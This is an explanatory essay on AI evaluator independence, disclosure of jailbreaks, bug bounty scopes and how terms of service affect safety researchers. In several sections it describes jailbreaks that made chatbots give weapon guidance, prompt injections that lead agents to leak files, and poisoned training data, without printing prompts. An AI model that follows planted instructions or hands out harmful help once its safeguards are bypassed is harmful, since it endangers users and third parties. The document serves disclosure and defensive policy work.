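Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised access like an employee's. Many safety researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise.

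### AEF-1 and the conditions for independence

Evaluators have tried to settle such terms in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 it published a standard and checklist called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. One checklist item is whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

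The Forum spelled out terms for evaluators inside companies in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which cites AEF-1 as one example of how to standardise such terms. More than 100 people signed it. Their main conditions were:

- Access: evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' data.
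- Payment: no payment depends on the findings, the developer neither owns nor governs the evaluator, and the two have no other significant business together. Funding should continue after an unflattering result.
- Publication: evaluators keep full editorial control. The company gets a limited time to seek redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
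- Disclosure: evaluators explain their methods, their access, the terms of the work and any conflicts of interest.

The signatories also wanted protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Testers chosen by developers evidently still have the fear that led independent testers to ask for a safe harbor.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine and shows that it has gaps. *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, whereas AEF-1's employment question covers only jobs held at the time of the evaluation. METR could still correctly answer "No" to that question when a member of its team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman found out about the discussions from METR's own disclosures, so METR had revealed the conflict even though the question did not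 require it.

Bak-Coleman also points to Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

### Can a chosen tester be a critic?

The main objection to selection, which Longpre and colleagues raised about developers' access programs, is that a company can quietly leave out its critics. Evaluators who do get in may also soften their reports, without being asked, because they hope to be invited back. Evaluators from the Global South are also consistently underrepresented, according to research cited by Adan and colleagues, and requirements such as professional certificates may make entry harder for people outside established firms.

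Defenders of letting developers choose their testers reply that a contract can protect the testers' independence. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI supports them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. If OpenAI withholds something important, Apollo can at least tell readers that its view was restricted. Anthropic, also a developer, says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

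These terms apply once the company has chosen an evaluator. They can stop it from vetoing a report, but they don't oblige it to invite a harsh evaluator or to renew the contract afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* therefore proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would reduce the companies' control over them. The Forum's signatories also wanted companies to offer independent researchers broader access, because they saw embedded evaluators as a complement to other outside scrutiny.

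## The case for publishing attacks in full and the case for holding them back

Anyone who finds a working jailbreak, whether a company evaluator or an outsider with an ordinary account, has to decide how much of it to publish. Publishing in full means including the exact prompts and any code, so a reader could repeat the attack the same day. Supporters and opponents of full publication often start from the same facts about jailbreaks.

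### Reasons to publish

If a paper reports that an attack works nine times in ten but leaves out the prompts, other researchers cannot easily check the figure, and they cannot use the attack to compare models. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025) calls for open sharing of prompts and results partly because the field lacked an up-to-date public set of jailbreaks for measuring progress.

Withholding attacks weakens defences too, because a developer that tests a new filter only on the attacks it knows will probably overrate the filter. Published attacks can also serve as training material. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes further training on jailbreak prompts as a promising way to make models more robust.

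Companies that build services on a model need to know what its safeguards cannot stop. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) argues that secrecy would leave them unaware of threats that determined attackers could discover. Publication also puts pressure on developers, as Bugtraq's supporters said about software vendors in the 1990s, and a researcher whose private report gets no useful reply has little other leverage.

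Some attackers may already know the method. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute described a way to bypass the safeguards of two leading developers. They thought the central idea was natural enough that sophisticated attackers were probably exploring something similar. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) makes the same argument about attacks that use fine-tuning.

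The argument for openness predates jailbreaks. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) quotes Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, whose team released a text-generating model in full in 2019. Socher at first criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of a similar model, arguing that such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they were, and saw this as a reason for more openness, saying "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible" so that researchers can expose misuse and guard against it.

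### Reasons to hold back

Coordinated disclosure of a software bug normally ends with a patch, but with a jailbreak there may be no patch to wait for. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attacks of its kind as "inherently complex to fix". The research team withheld its findings for the time being, although Anthropic had sent it no meaningful feedback.

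Davies and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from much the same fact. Their attack exploits basic properties of classifiers, so no single patch removes it, and they argued that defenders everywhere should therefore know about it. But they could recommend a defence: looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. A researcher with no defence to recommend would be warning people about a danger they could do little to reduce.

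The same attack may also work on several companies' models, so a researcher who warns one developer, waits for its fix and then publishes may leave the others exposed. The problem is worse for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) argues for publication on the grounds that secrecy achieves little when any user who can write a prompt can carry out the attack. But an attack that is easy to use may still be hard to find, and secrecy does stop people who could paste the prompt but would not have thought of it themselves. *ADVERSA* (2026) withholds its successful prompts because the exact wording could help attackers without adding much for researchers.

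Attackers can also move fast. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by the security firm Rapid7 that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited software vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. The paper uses the figure to explain why overstretched defenders need researchers to share what they find, but the figure is at least as good an argument for making sure a defence exists before publishing an attack.

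### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford, offered a way to weigh these arguments. They noticed that people arguing over the release of AI text generators had borrowed reasoning from software security without checking that it applied to AI. Their analysis covers only whether publication increases or reduces deliberate misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a researcher could accept that a paper helps attackers on balance and still have good reason to publish it.

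The harm from publication depends first on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask themselves what decision they would like the whole field to make.

The harm also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. Some attackers never read research papers. A paper may leave out something they need, or it may describe a defence in enough detail to help them evade it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made exploit code and published jailbreak prompts widen it to include people with almost no skill.

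Publication helps defenders little if they already knew of the danger or would soon have found it. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to deploy everywhere. All these factors matter more when an attack could do more damage.

This analysis supports disclosing software bugs, because attackers often find them anyway and a patch usually removes the flaw completely and is easy to distribute. For AI research, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are on average harder to fix than software flaws.

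They were writing about faked text and speech, and a jailbreak is more like a software bug than those are. The table applies their factors to jailbreaks and software bugs.

| Factor | Software bug | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Likely for a simple rewording, less so for a method that takes experts months |
| How much skill does the published version demand? | Little if it includes exploit code, otherwise more | Almost none if it includes the prompt |
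| Is there a complete fix? | Usually, often within weeks | Sometimes only a partial one, which may also block harmless requests |
| How does the fix spread? | Through updates, some of them automatic | At once on the developer's servers, but not to weights people have already downloaded |
| Who can act on a warning? | The vendor, and users who can update or stop using the program | Mainly the developer and companies that build on the model |

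Developers can fix a model quickly on their own servers, which favours publication. The last row counts heavily against it. If criminals use a jailbroken model to attack a hospital, the hospital may not use that model at all, and its staff have nothing to update when they read about the jailbreak.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 companies run chatbots on one developer's model and 1,000 criminals would use a certain jailbreak if they knew it. Until the developer fixes the model, each criminal who knows the jailbreak makes one attack a week, and the attacks are spread evenly across the chatbots.

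At the start, 100 of the 1,000 criminals know the method. If the researcher tells only the developer, the fix takes 8 weeks, and those 100 criminals make 800 attacks before it arrives. If she publishes everything, all 1,000 criminals learn the method. Public pressure shortens the wait for a fix to 6 weeks, and 20 of the companies read her paper and block the method on their own chatbots. That stops a fifth of the attacks but leaves 800 a week, or 4,800 over the 6 weeks, so she should tell only the developer.

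The other rows of the table each change one number from this starting point.

| Change | Attacks if she holds back | Attacks if she publishes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 4,800 | Hold back |
| 80% of the criminals already know the method | 6,400 | 4,800 | Publish |
| The fix takes 52 weeks without publicity | 5,200 | 4,800 | Publish |
| 90 companies can block the method themselves | 800 | 600 | Publish |

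Publishing becomes the better choice if more than 60% of the criminals know the method, if the fix would take more than 48 weeks without publicity, or if at least 87 companies can protect themselves. A slow fix favours publication only if publicity speeds it up. If the developer needed 52 weeks either way, publishing would lead to 41,600 attacks instead of 5,200.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument that capable attackers already know about an attack. The argument should consider all would-be attackers, of whom the most capable may be a small share. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise warn against judging a publication by its effect on states that could have done the research themselves.

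### Partial release

The researcher could instead describe the kind of attack and leave out the prompts. Suppose that 50 of the 900 criminals who didn't know the method can rebuild it from her description, while the same 20 companies block it and the fix still takes 6 weeks. The total is 720 attacks, fewer than with either secrecy or full publication. If 67 or more criminals can rebuild it, secrecy is again the better choice.

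Davies and colleagues published no attack prompts or code and left out significant details of their method. To test how hard the attack would be to rebuild, they watched experienced research engineers try to implement it from the public paper. They concluded that an attacker would need substantial further research to succeed against a real system. Few researchers who withhold details report a check like this.

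Other papers share the details only with vetted readers. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* prints its prompt templates with the harmful content removed and offers the full outputs on request for legitimate research. *ADVERSA* names the general kinds of framing that worked and gives summaries of two withheld test objectives to verified AI safety researchers. An individual author must then decide who should get access, as developers do in their access programs, usually without a way to check identities.

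In the worked example, privately telling the developer and the 20 companies would lead to the fewest attacks, 640, even though the fix would take the full 8 weeks. But if the details leaked to just 25 more criminals, this approach would lose its advantage over telling only the developer.

A researcher can also publish the paper and delay the code, but this may gain less time than it seems to. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turned published descriptions of jailbreaks into working programs so that researchers could compare them under the same conditions, and acknowledges that this could also make misuse easier. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned that a paper without code often prompts further work that makes its ideas easier to apply.

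Researchers who build AI agents that can break into computer systems on their own usually take care that their experiments do no damage, but they seldom take steps against later misuse. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers presenting such agents. Of these papers, 91% described controls on the experiment, such as running the agent in a sealed-off environment. Although 57% acknowledged that criminals could misuse the work, only 15% reported a concrete step to prevent it. The code was public for 39% of the papers, and 7% reported withholding or restricting it for security reasons. Researchers bypassed a model's safeguards in nine of the studies, and none of those nine papers mentioned telling the model's developer.

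### What conferences require

Researchers who want to publish at a major conference must also follow its rules, which call for both openness and caution. The rules mostly require authors to explain their choices and let them decide which prompts are too dangerous to print.

USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for its 2027 security symposium, requires every submission to say how readers can get the code and data or why they cannot. It accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep material private, but asks authors to show that material to reviewers in confidence if they can. Authors can request an embargo until the symposium opens in August 2027, about seven months after the first batch of final papers is due. USENIX required an ethics appendix for 2026 but now only strongly encourages one, though reviewers may still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

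The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy is stricter about warning vendors. For 2027, it requires authors to report any vulnerability by the deadline for answering reviewers' questions and allows longer delays only in exceptional cases. Every author must fill in an ethics field, and anyone presenting a new mode of attack should discuss in detail how others could use it to cause harm. An ethics committee examines papers that reviewers flag and can recommend rejection.

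The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) expects papers to include enough information for others to reproduce the results. It also says that authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. Taken literally, this could let a developer decide when a paper appears if its policy sets no deadline for granting permission to publish. Anthropic's bug bounty policy sets no such deadline. But the NeurIPS rule applies only to security vulnerabilities, which may not include jailbreaks.

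NeurIPS can revoke the publication status of a paper that breaks its code of ethics. But according to its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), those reviewers mainly see papers flagged by the ordinary review process, which alone decides on acceptance.

ICLR doesn't require an ethics statement but suggests one for papers with potentially harmful insights. ICML's *Research Ethics* expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks and explain their decisions, and strongly encourages them to propose ways to reduce those risks. It also lists terms of use among the legal matters that reviewers can flag, so a tester who broke a developer's usage policy to find a jailbreak may have to justify the violation again when she submits the paper.

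## Is a jailbreak a security vulnerability?

NeurIPS's disclosure rule covers only security vulnerabilities, so an author who has found a jailbreak needs to know whether it counts as one. Developers face the same question whenever someone sends them a jailbreak. If they treat it as a vulnerability, it goes to a security team that is used to reports from outsiders. The finder may receive a bounty, the jailbreak may get a catalogue number, and the finder can point to a customary deadline for publication. If they treat it as a content problem, they usually handle it with complaints about offensive answers, with no payment or deadline. The company's promise not to sue over security research may also not cover the finder.

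*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes an attempt in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The company's bounty program excluded problems with the model and sent people to a general safety address. Barton-Cooper emailed screenshots there, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

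### The case for the label

A jailbreak gets a request past a safeguard that the developer built to block it. If the safeguard were a password check, people would readily call the bypass a vulnerability.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has treated a jailbreak as a security vulnerability. In January 2025 it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, which uses the phrase "jailbreak vulnerability". When its staff tried the method, ChatGPT removed the request, flagged it as a violation of the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. CERT/CC had notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published 45 days later, its usual deadline for software. By then OpenAI had mitigated the problem.

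Three months later, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two jailbreaks, one of which worked on eight companies' services with almost identical wording. CERT/CC considered them low in severity on their own but thought the risk was greater because they worked across the industry. Several companies changed their services in response.

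DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disagreed with the classification, replying that the report described "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in its architecture. It still promised to keep improving its protections. The note names DeepSeek among the services that the first jailbreak affects, but its vendor record lists the company as "Not Affected".

### The case against it

Jailbreaks do not fit the usual definition of a vulnerability well. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the definition behind the CVE catalogue, which requires an exploitable weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. A jailbroken chatbot normally reveals nobody's data and keeps running. It has arguably lost some integrity, since it no longer behaves as its developer intended, but only in the attacker's own conversation.

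A jailbreak may also not be caused by any faulty line of code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that AI models are shaped by data, unlike ordinary software, which is shaped by a programmer's logic. Their weaknesses are therefore often harder to pinpoint, even when they are easy to exploit. To remove one, a developer may have to retrain the model or redefine its purpose.

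Some jailbreaks have an identifiable cause, though. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a hacking contest whose organisers found they had connected a safety filter to a model too permissively. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model again with an instruction to refuse, instead of returning a refusal itself. This made jailbreaks easier, and an engineer could correct it like any other configuration error.

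Another difficulty is that models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Cattell and colleagues compare this with a spam filter, which is expected to miss some emails. A report of one missed email is therefore of little use, but a report that explains an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. By this reasoning, one forbidden answer may be an ordinary error, while a method that reliably produces such answers deserves a response. Because the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time, "reliably" has to be defined with a number. For attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

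Finally, many jailbreaks produce nothing that the user could not have found elsewhere. Google (2023) did not offer rewards for harmful answers that were already available online, and OpenAI now excludes jailbreaks whose results are easy to find with a search engine. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks applies the same idea. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily attackers can obtain it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated "Informational" regardless of the other three.

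Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that did so today would score zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

The scale grew out of a dispute about severity. On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, after learning of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its own tests, several weaker models identified the same software vulnerabilities, and every model it tried reproduced the one exploit in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding the jailbreak minor, but it had no agreed scale to support that case. The government lifted the controls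 on 30 June.

A jailbreak is less serious if the answer it produces is available elsewhere, but it can still be a vulnerability. Security teams record trivial software flaws as vulnerabilities too, and give them low severity scores.

### How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sort reports

Google opened a separate reward program for AI flaws in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. (A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants where a model will read it, such as in an email, so that the model treats it as an instruction.) Google said a vulnerability program was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asked people to report them inside its products.

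Google's program does pay for certain consequences of an attack. A researcher can earn $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in Google's main products, and $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data. A researcher who uses a prompt injection to steal someone's emails should describe the theft, because the injection alone does not qualify.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product reporting. They could mark an answer as unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and could not track the report. They could also file a legal complaint, on a form that did not commit Google to act. Neither route let them describe the method behind a jailbreak, which engineers need. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta and SpaceXAI as other companies that exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic is a partial exception because it has opened an unpaid channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks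 in Fable 5.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced the company's rules for rating vulnerabilities in AI systems. In the version in use in November 2024, Microsoft rated a prompt injection by its effect. An injection was "critical" if it let an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything, and "important", one level lower, if the victim had to click something. If the attacker could only influence what the model wrote, Microsoft called it a "content-related issue" and assessed it separately under its principles for responsible AI.

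Microsoft applied similar reasoning to poisoned training data, which can plant hidden behaviour in a model. It rated the severity as critical if other people relied on the model or saw its output, and low if only the attacker did.

OpenAI's public safety program makes a similar distinction. A jailbreak that gets a model to use rude language, for example, does not qualify. More jailbreaks could qualify under OpenAI's wording than under Google's, because it excludes general policy bypasses only when they are "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact".

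These rules work well when the victim is another user. Someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting him has harmed nobody else, so a security team can reasonably put other work first. But someone who gets weapon instructions in his own conversation may use them to harm people who have never used the product, and a test that looks for damage to other users' accounts or data will miss that harm.

### The British proposal

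In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute proposed borrowing software security procedures without first deciding whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* uses the term "safeguard bypass" instead. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* covers both Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. Both adapt the NCSC's existing advice on vulnerability disclosure.

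Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* sets out advice that a developer should define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what success looks like. The developer should look for weaknesses and deal with them before inviting outsiders. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique ID and providing tools for copying and sharing it.

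The two agencies hoped such programs would keep safeguards effective after release and encourage responsible disclosure. They also warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, that a company should have sound basic security before starting a program, and that a program does not by itself make a model safer.

Their open questions include most of the hard ones, such as how to fix a reported weakness, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used. A jailbreak that matters little in a homework helper could matter a great deal in a system that controls laboratory equipment. The proposal gives developers a sensible way to run a program but doesn't explain how to decide which bypasses are urgent.

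### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues wanted a separate process for all unwanted behaviour, including bias and other failures that involve no attacker. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The developer would publish a model card describing the system, its purpose and its known limits, and any behaviour that contradicted the card would count as a flaw.

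A developer might promise in a malware detector's model card that the detector misses no more than one malicious program in ten. Someone who thinks it misses more collects examples and sends them to the developer. The developer first checks that the examples support the reporter's claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card. The developer can reject the report or ask for more data if the examples are unrepresentative, since anyone can make a good detector look bad by showing only its mistakes.

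If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues consider this the main component of their process, because the developer is sometimes the only party able to check a claim about its own model. The panel could examine confidential data that the developer would not show the finder. The process would also include rerunning the examples from accepted reports on later versions of the model, in case the flaw came back.

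The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the card, and can limit what counts as a violation by promising little. One limit the paper gives as acceptable is a statement that a language model has no protections, so prompt injections do not count as violations. The paper partly addresses this weakness with a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose becomes part of its scope, even if the developer never mentioned it.

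The contest that McGregor and colleagues describe tested this process. Over two days in August 2024, at the DEF CON hacking conference, 495 participants submitted 200 reports on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had demonstrated a known kind of failure once, without showing a systematic flaw.

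To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a wider failure. Participants found they could mass-produce single-prompt jailbreaks, so by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for those. The change annoyed one security engineer, but he went on to collect systematic evidence and earned $2,350 of the $7,400 paid out. The higher standard evidently led him to submit better reports, though he might have given up without the early $50 payments.

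Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. In response, the judges changed the model card to exclude legal advice. The change warns careful users, but the model behaved as before, and a model card would not stop someone deliberately using a jailbreak.

The trial also largely didn't test the independent panel, because the judges came from OLMo's own safety program. Volunteers were available to take the participants' side.

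### Three reports under the competing tests

Suppose a developer receives three reports. In the first, a user got the chatbot to reply rudely. The second contains a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons. In the third, an email with a hidden instruction makes an AI agent send its owner's files to a stranger. The table applies each test to these reports.

| Test | Rude reply | Biological weapons jailbreak | Agent that leaks files |
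|---|---|---|---|
| CVE definition | Not a vulnerability | Doubtful, because no data leaks and the service keeps running | Vulnerability, because it breaks confidentiality |
| Google's 2025 program | Excluded as a content issue | Excluded as a jailbreak | Eligible because of the leak |
| Microsoft's 2024 table | Content-related issue | Content-related issue | Critical, or important if the owner must click something |
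| OpenAI's public program | Excluded by name | Excluded, though private campaigns have covered biological risks | Eligible if it works at least half the time |
| British proposal | A bypass only if a safeguard was meant to stop it | A clear safeguard bypass | Ordinary vulnerability disclosure already covers it |
| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | A flaw if the card promises politeness and the rudeness is systematic | A flaw if the card promises to block such answers | A flaw if the card promises to protect users' data |

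The tests give largely the same results for the rude reply and the leaked files, but different results for the biological weapons jailbreak, which could do the most damage of the three. Google's and Microsoft's rules put that jailbreak in the same category as the rude reply. Grouping them is a defensible way to assign work between teams if the team receiving the report can recognise an emergency and act on it.

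### What evidence would settle it

Much of the disagreement is over whether developers can fix a reported jailbreak permanently. Google excludes content-related problems from its program, which is built around individual bugs, because it says they require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave has seen many such reports because he runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, but their article gives no figures on how long the fixes last.

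Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 took less than three weeks, which shows that a quick fix is possible. But its success rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in the Amazon report, and an attacker who finds it blocked will try a variation.

A better test would track a large set of reported jailbreaks after AI developers declared them fixed. Testers would try the original prompts and reworded versions, repeat both on the next few models, and count how many harmless requests each fix blocked. If most fixes held without blocking too many harmless requests, jailbreaks would suit the usual process of reporting a flaw privately, fixing it and then publishing it. If rewording usually defeated the fixes within days, a publication deadline would achieve less, and developers would do better to use the reports to improve their safeguards overall.

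Some indirect evidence suggests that developers' efforts to prevent jailbreaks matter. Computer Weekly reports that the AI Security Institute found wide variation in protection among the systems it tested. If developers could do little about jailbreaks, the systems should have been more alike. But a developer can build strong safeguards overall and still struggle to fix a particular weakness.

Researchers could also gather evidence on harm by comparing what people achieve with a jailbroken model and with a search engine. This would show how often the "available elsewhere" exclusion is justified. They would have to test each subject separately, since a model might add little to online information about picking locks but a lot to information about growing a virus.

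A jailbreak could still count as a vulnerability even if fixes for it turned out not to last. CERT/CC allows more time for software flaws that can only be fixed by changing a technical standard, and it still calls them vulnerabilities.

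## Do account bans and terms of service deter good-faith research?

Someone who finds a jailbreak has usually broken the developer's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that such terms deter good-faith researchers from running important tests. The terms give developers grounds to close a tester's account, but it is harder to establish how often they do so and how much research the threat prevents.

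### What the contracts forbid

Four large developers forbid jailbreaking unless they have agreed to it. Their rules appear in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November; Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025); and the acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026), previously SpaceXAI and xAI. Google's wording comes from *Acceptable Use and Prohibited Conduct*, a July 2026 record by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

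| Developer | Getting past safeguards | Reverse engineering and automation | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" | Bans reverse engineering to extract a model's protected reasoning | Partners that OpenAI approves case by case |
| Anthropic | Bans jailbreaking and prompt injection | Consumer terms ban reverse engineering, and automated access without an API key | Anyone with Anthropic's prior authorization |
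| Google | Bans jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection | Not covered in the same clause | Participants in Google's "safety and bug testing programs" |
| SpaceXSI | Bans jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection | Bans reverse engineering and unauthorized bots | Its official red team, and people with its written consent |

Nearly every exemption requires the developer's permission first. Google's exemption may not help jailbreak testers, since its bounty program for AI flaws excludes jailbreaks. Under Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), the company "may make exceptions" on scientific or educational grounds, but a researcher cannot know beforehand whether she will get one. SpaceXSI's exemption has become more formal than the one in an earlier xAI policy, which required only the company's "official blessing".

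In its rules on training rival models, OpenAI expressly allows people to use its models for research, evaluation and benchmarking, but this does not lift its ban on unsolicited safety testing. A benchmark that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests could count as either permitted evaluation or forbidden testing.

Each developer also lists forbidden content, such as help with weapons, so a tester who asks for a bomb recipe may break two rules with one prompt. Google may treat even a failed test as misuse, because its help page describes "attempting to generate" prohibited material that way. Anthropic says that triggering one of its real-time blocks does not by itself indicate a violation.

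The limits on automation matter because a researcher may need thousands of requests to measure how often an attack works. Anthropic lets her automate them if she pays for an API key, a code that lets her own program send requests, but she still needs authorization for the jailbreaks. SpaceXSI also bans harvesting outputs, which arguably includes saving thousands of answers for analysis.

Anthropic's consumer terms also contain a broader clause that bars users from doing anything that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read broadly, this could cover a tester who publishes an embarrassing jailbreak, whether or not Anthropic would use it that way. The terms make users responsible for losses and legal fees that Anthropic incurs because of a breach.

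### From a flag to a closed account

Suppose a graduate student sends several thousand jailbreak prompts to Gemini through Google's API. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan the prompts and answers, which Google keeps for 55 days. If the project keeps looking suspicious, Google may flag it for review by authorized employees, who can confirm or correct the automated judgement.

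Google may then email her to ask what she is doing and how she could comply. This is her best chance to explain that the work is research, though Google does not promise to ask. It can also limit her use, suspend her temporarily or, for serious violations, end her access permanently. Any notice of a suspension or closure includes a link for appeals.

OpenAI and Anthropic can both warn users and close their accounts. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* describes a warning as a chance to change course and says the account may be deactivated if violations continue. A jailbreak researcher cannot easily change course, because her experiment requires the violations. Anthropic may also slow users' access or suspend them. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to an appeal form and has carried a notice that replies were taking longer than normal.

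A ban can also stop work unrelated to jailbreaks. The student may use the same account to write code, analyse data or run a different experiment for her thesis. At Google, a permanent closure can extend to "other Google services", so she could lose more than access to the model. In a forum post, *Account banned with no warning, no explanation*, a user describes losing ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and a personal subscription at once, after a termination notice linked to the user's company. The post gives only one side of the dispute, and the user was not a safety researcher.

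A ban may also affect the student's colleagues. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* warns that Anthropic can cut off a whole organisation. Anthropic also bars banned users from opening another account, using an existing one or getting access through someone else, so a researcher who obeys the rule has to stop using Claude.

Few banned users get their accounts back on appeal. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals (about 4% of appeals) for the second half of 2024. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported another 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals. In the second half of 2025, the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (about 3%).

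These figures are weak evidence about researchers, because Anthropic's grounds for a ban include opening an account from an unsupported country, and many of the people who appealed may have deserved their bans. A researcher with a published project and a university address might have a much better chance than 3%, or she might wait as long as everyone else and still be refused. But she can look up only the totals before she starts, and they are not encouraging.

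### Recorded warnings and bans

The best-known case is Midjourney's repeated suspension of Reid Southen, who was working with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Longpre and colleagues cite the pair's 2024 article as evidence that companies had suspended good-faith researchers without warning, explanation or an opportunity to appeal. Their own comparison of company policies lists Midjourney as having an appeals process, but that process may not have helped Southen. The suspensions disrupted his work but did not stop him and Marcus from publishing.

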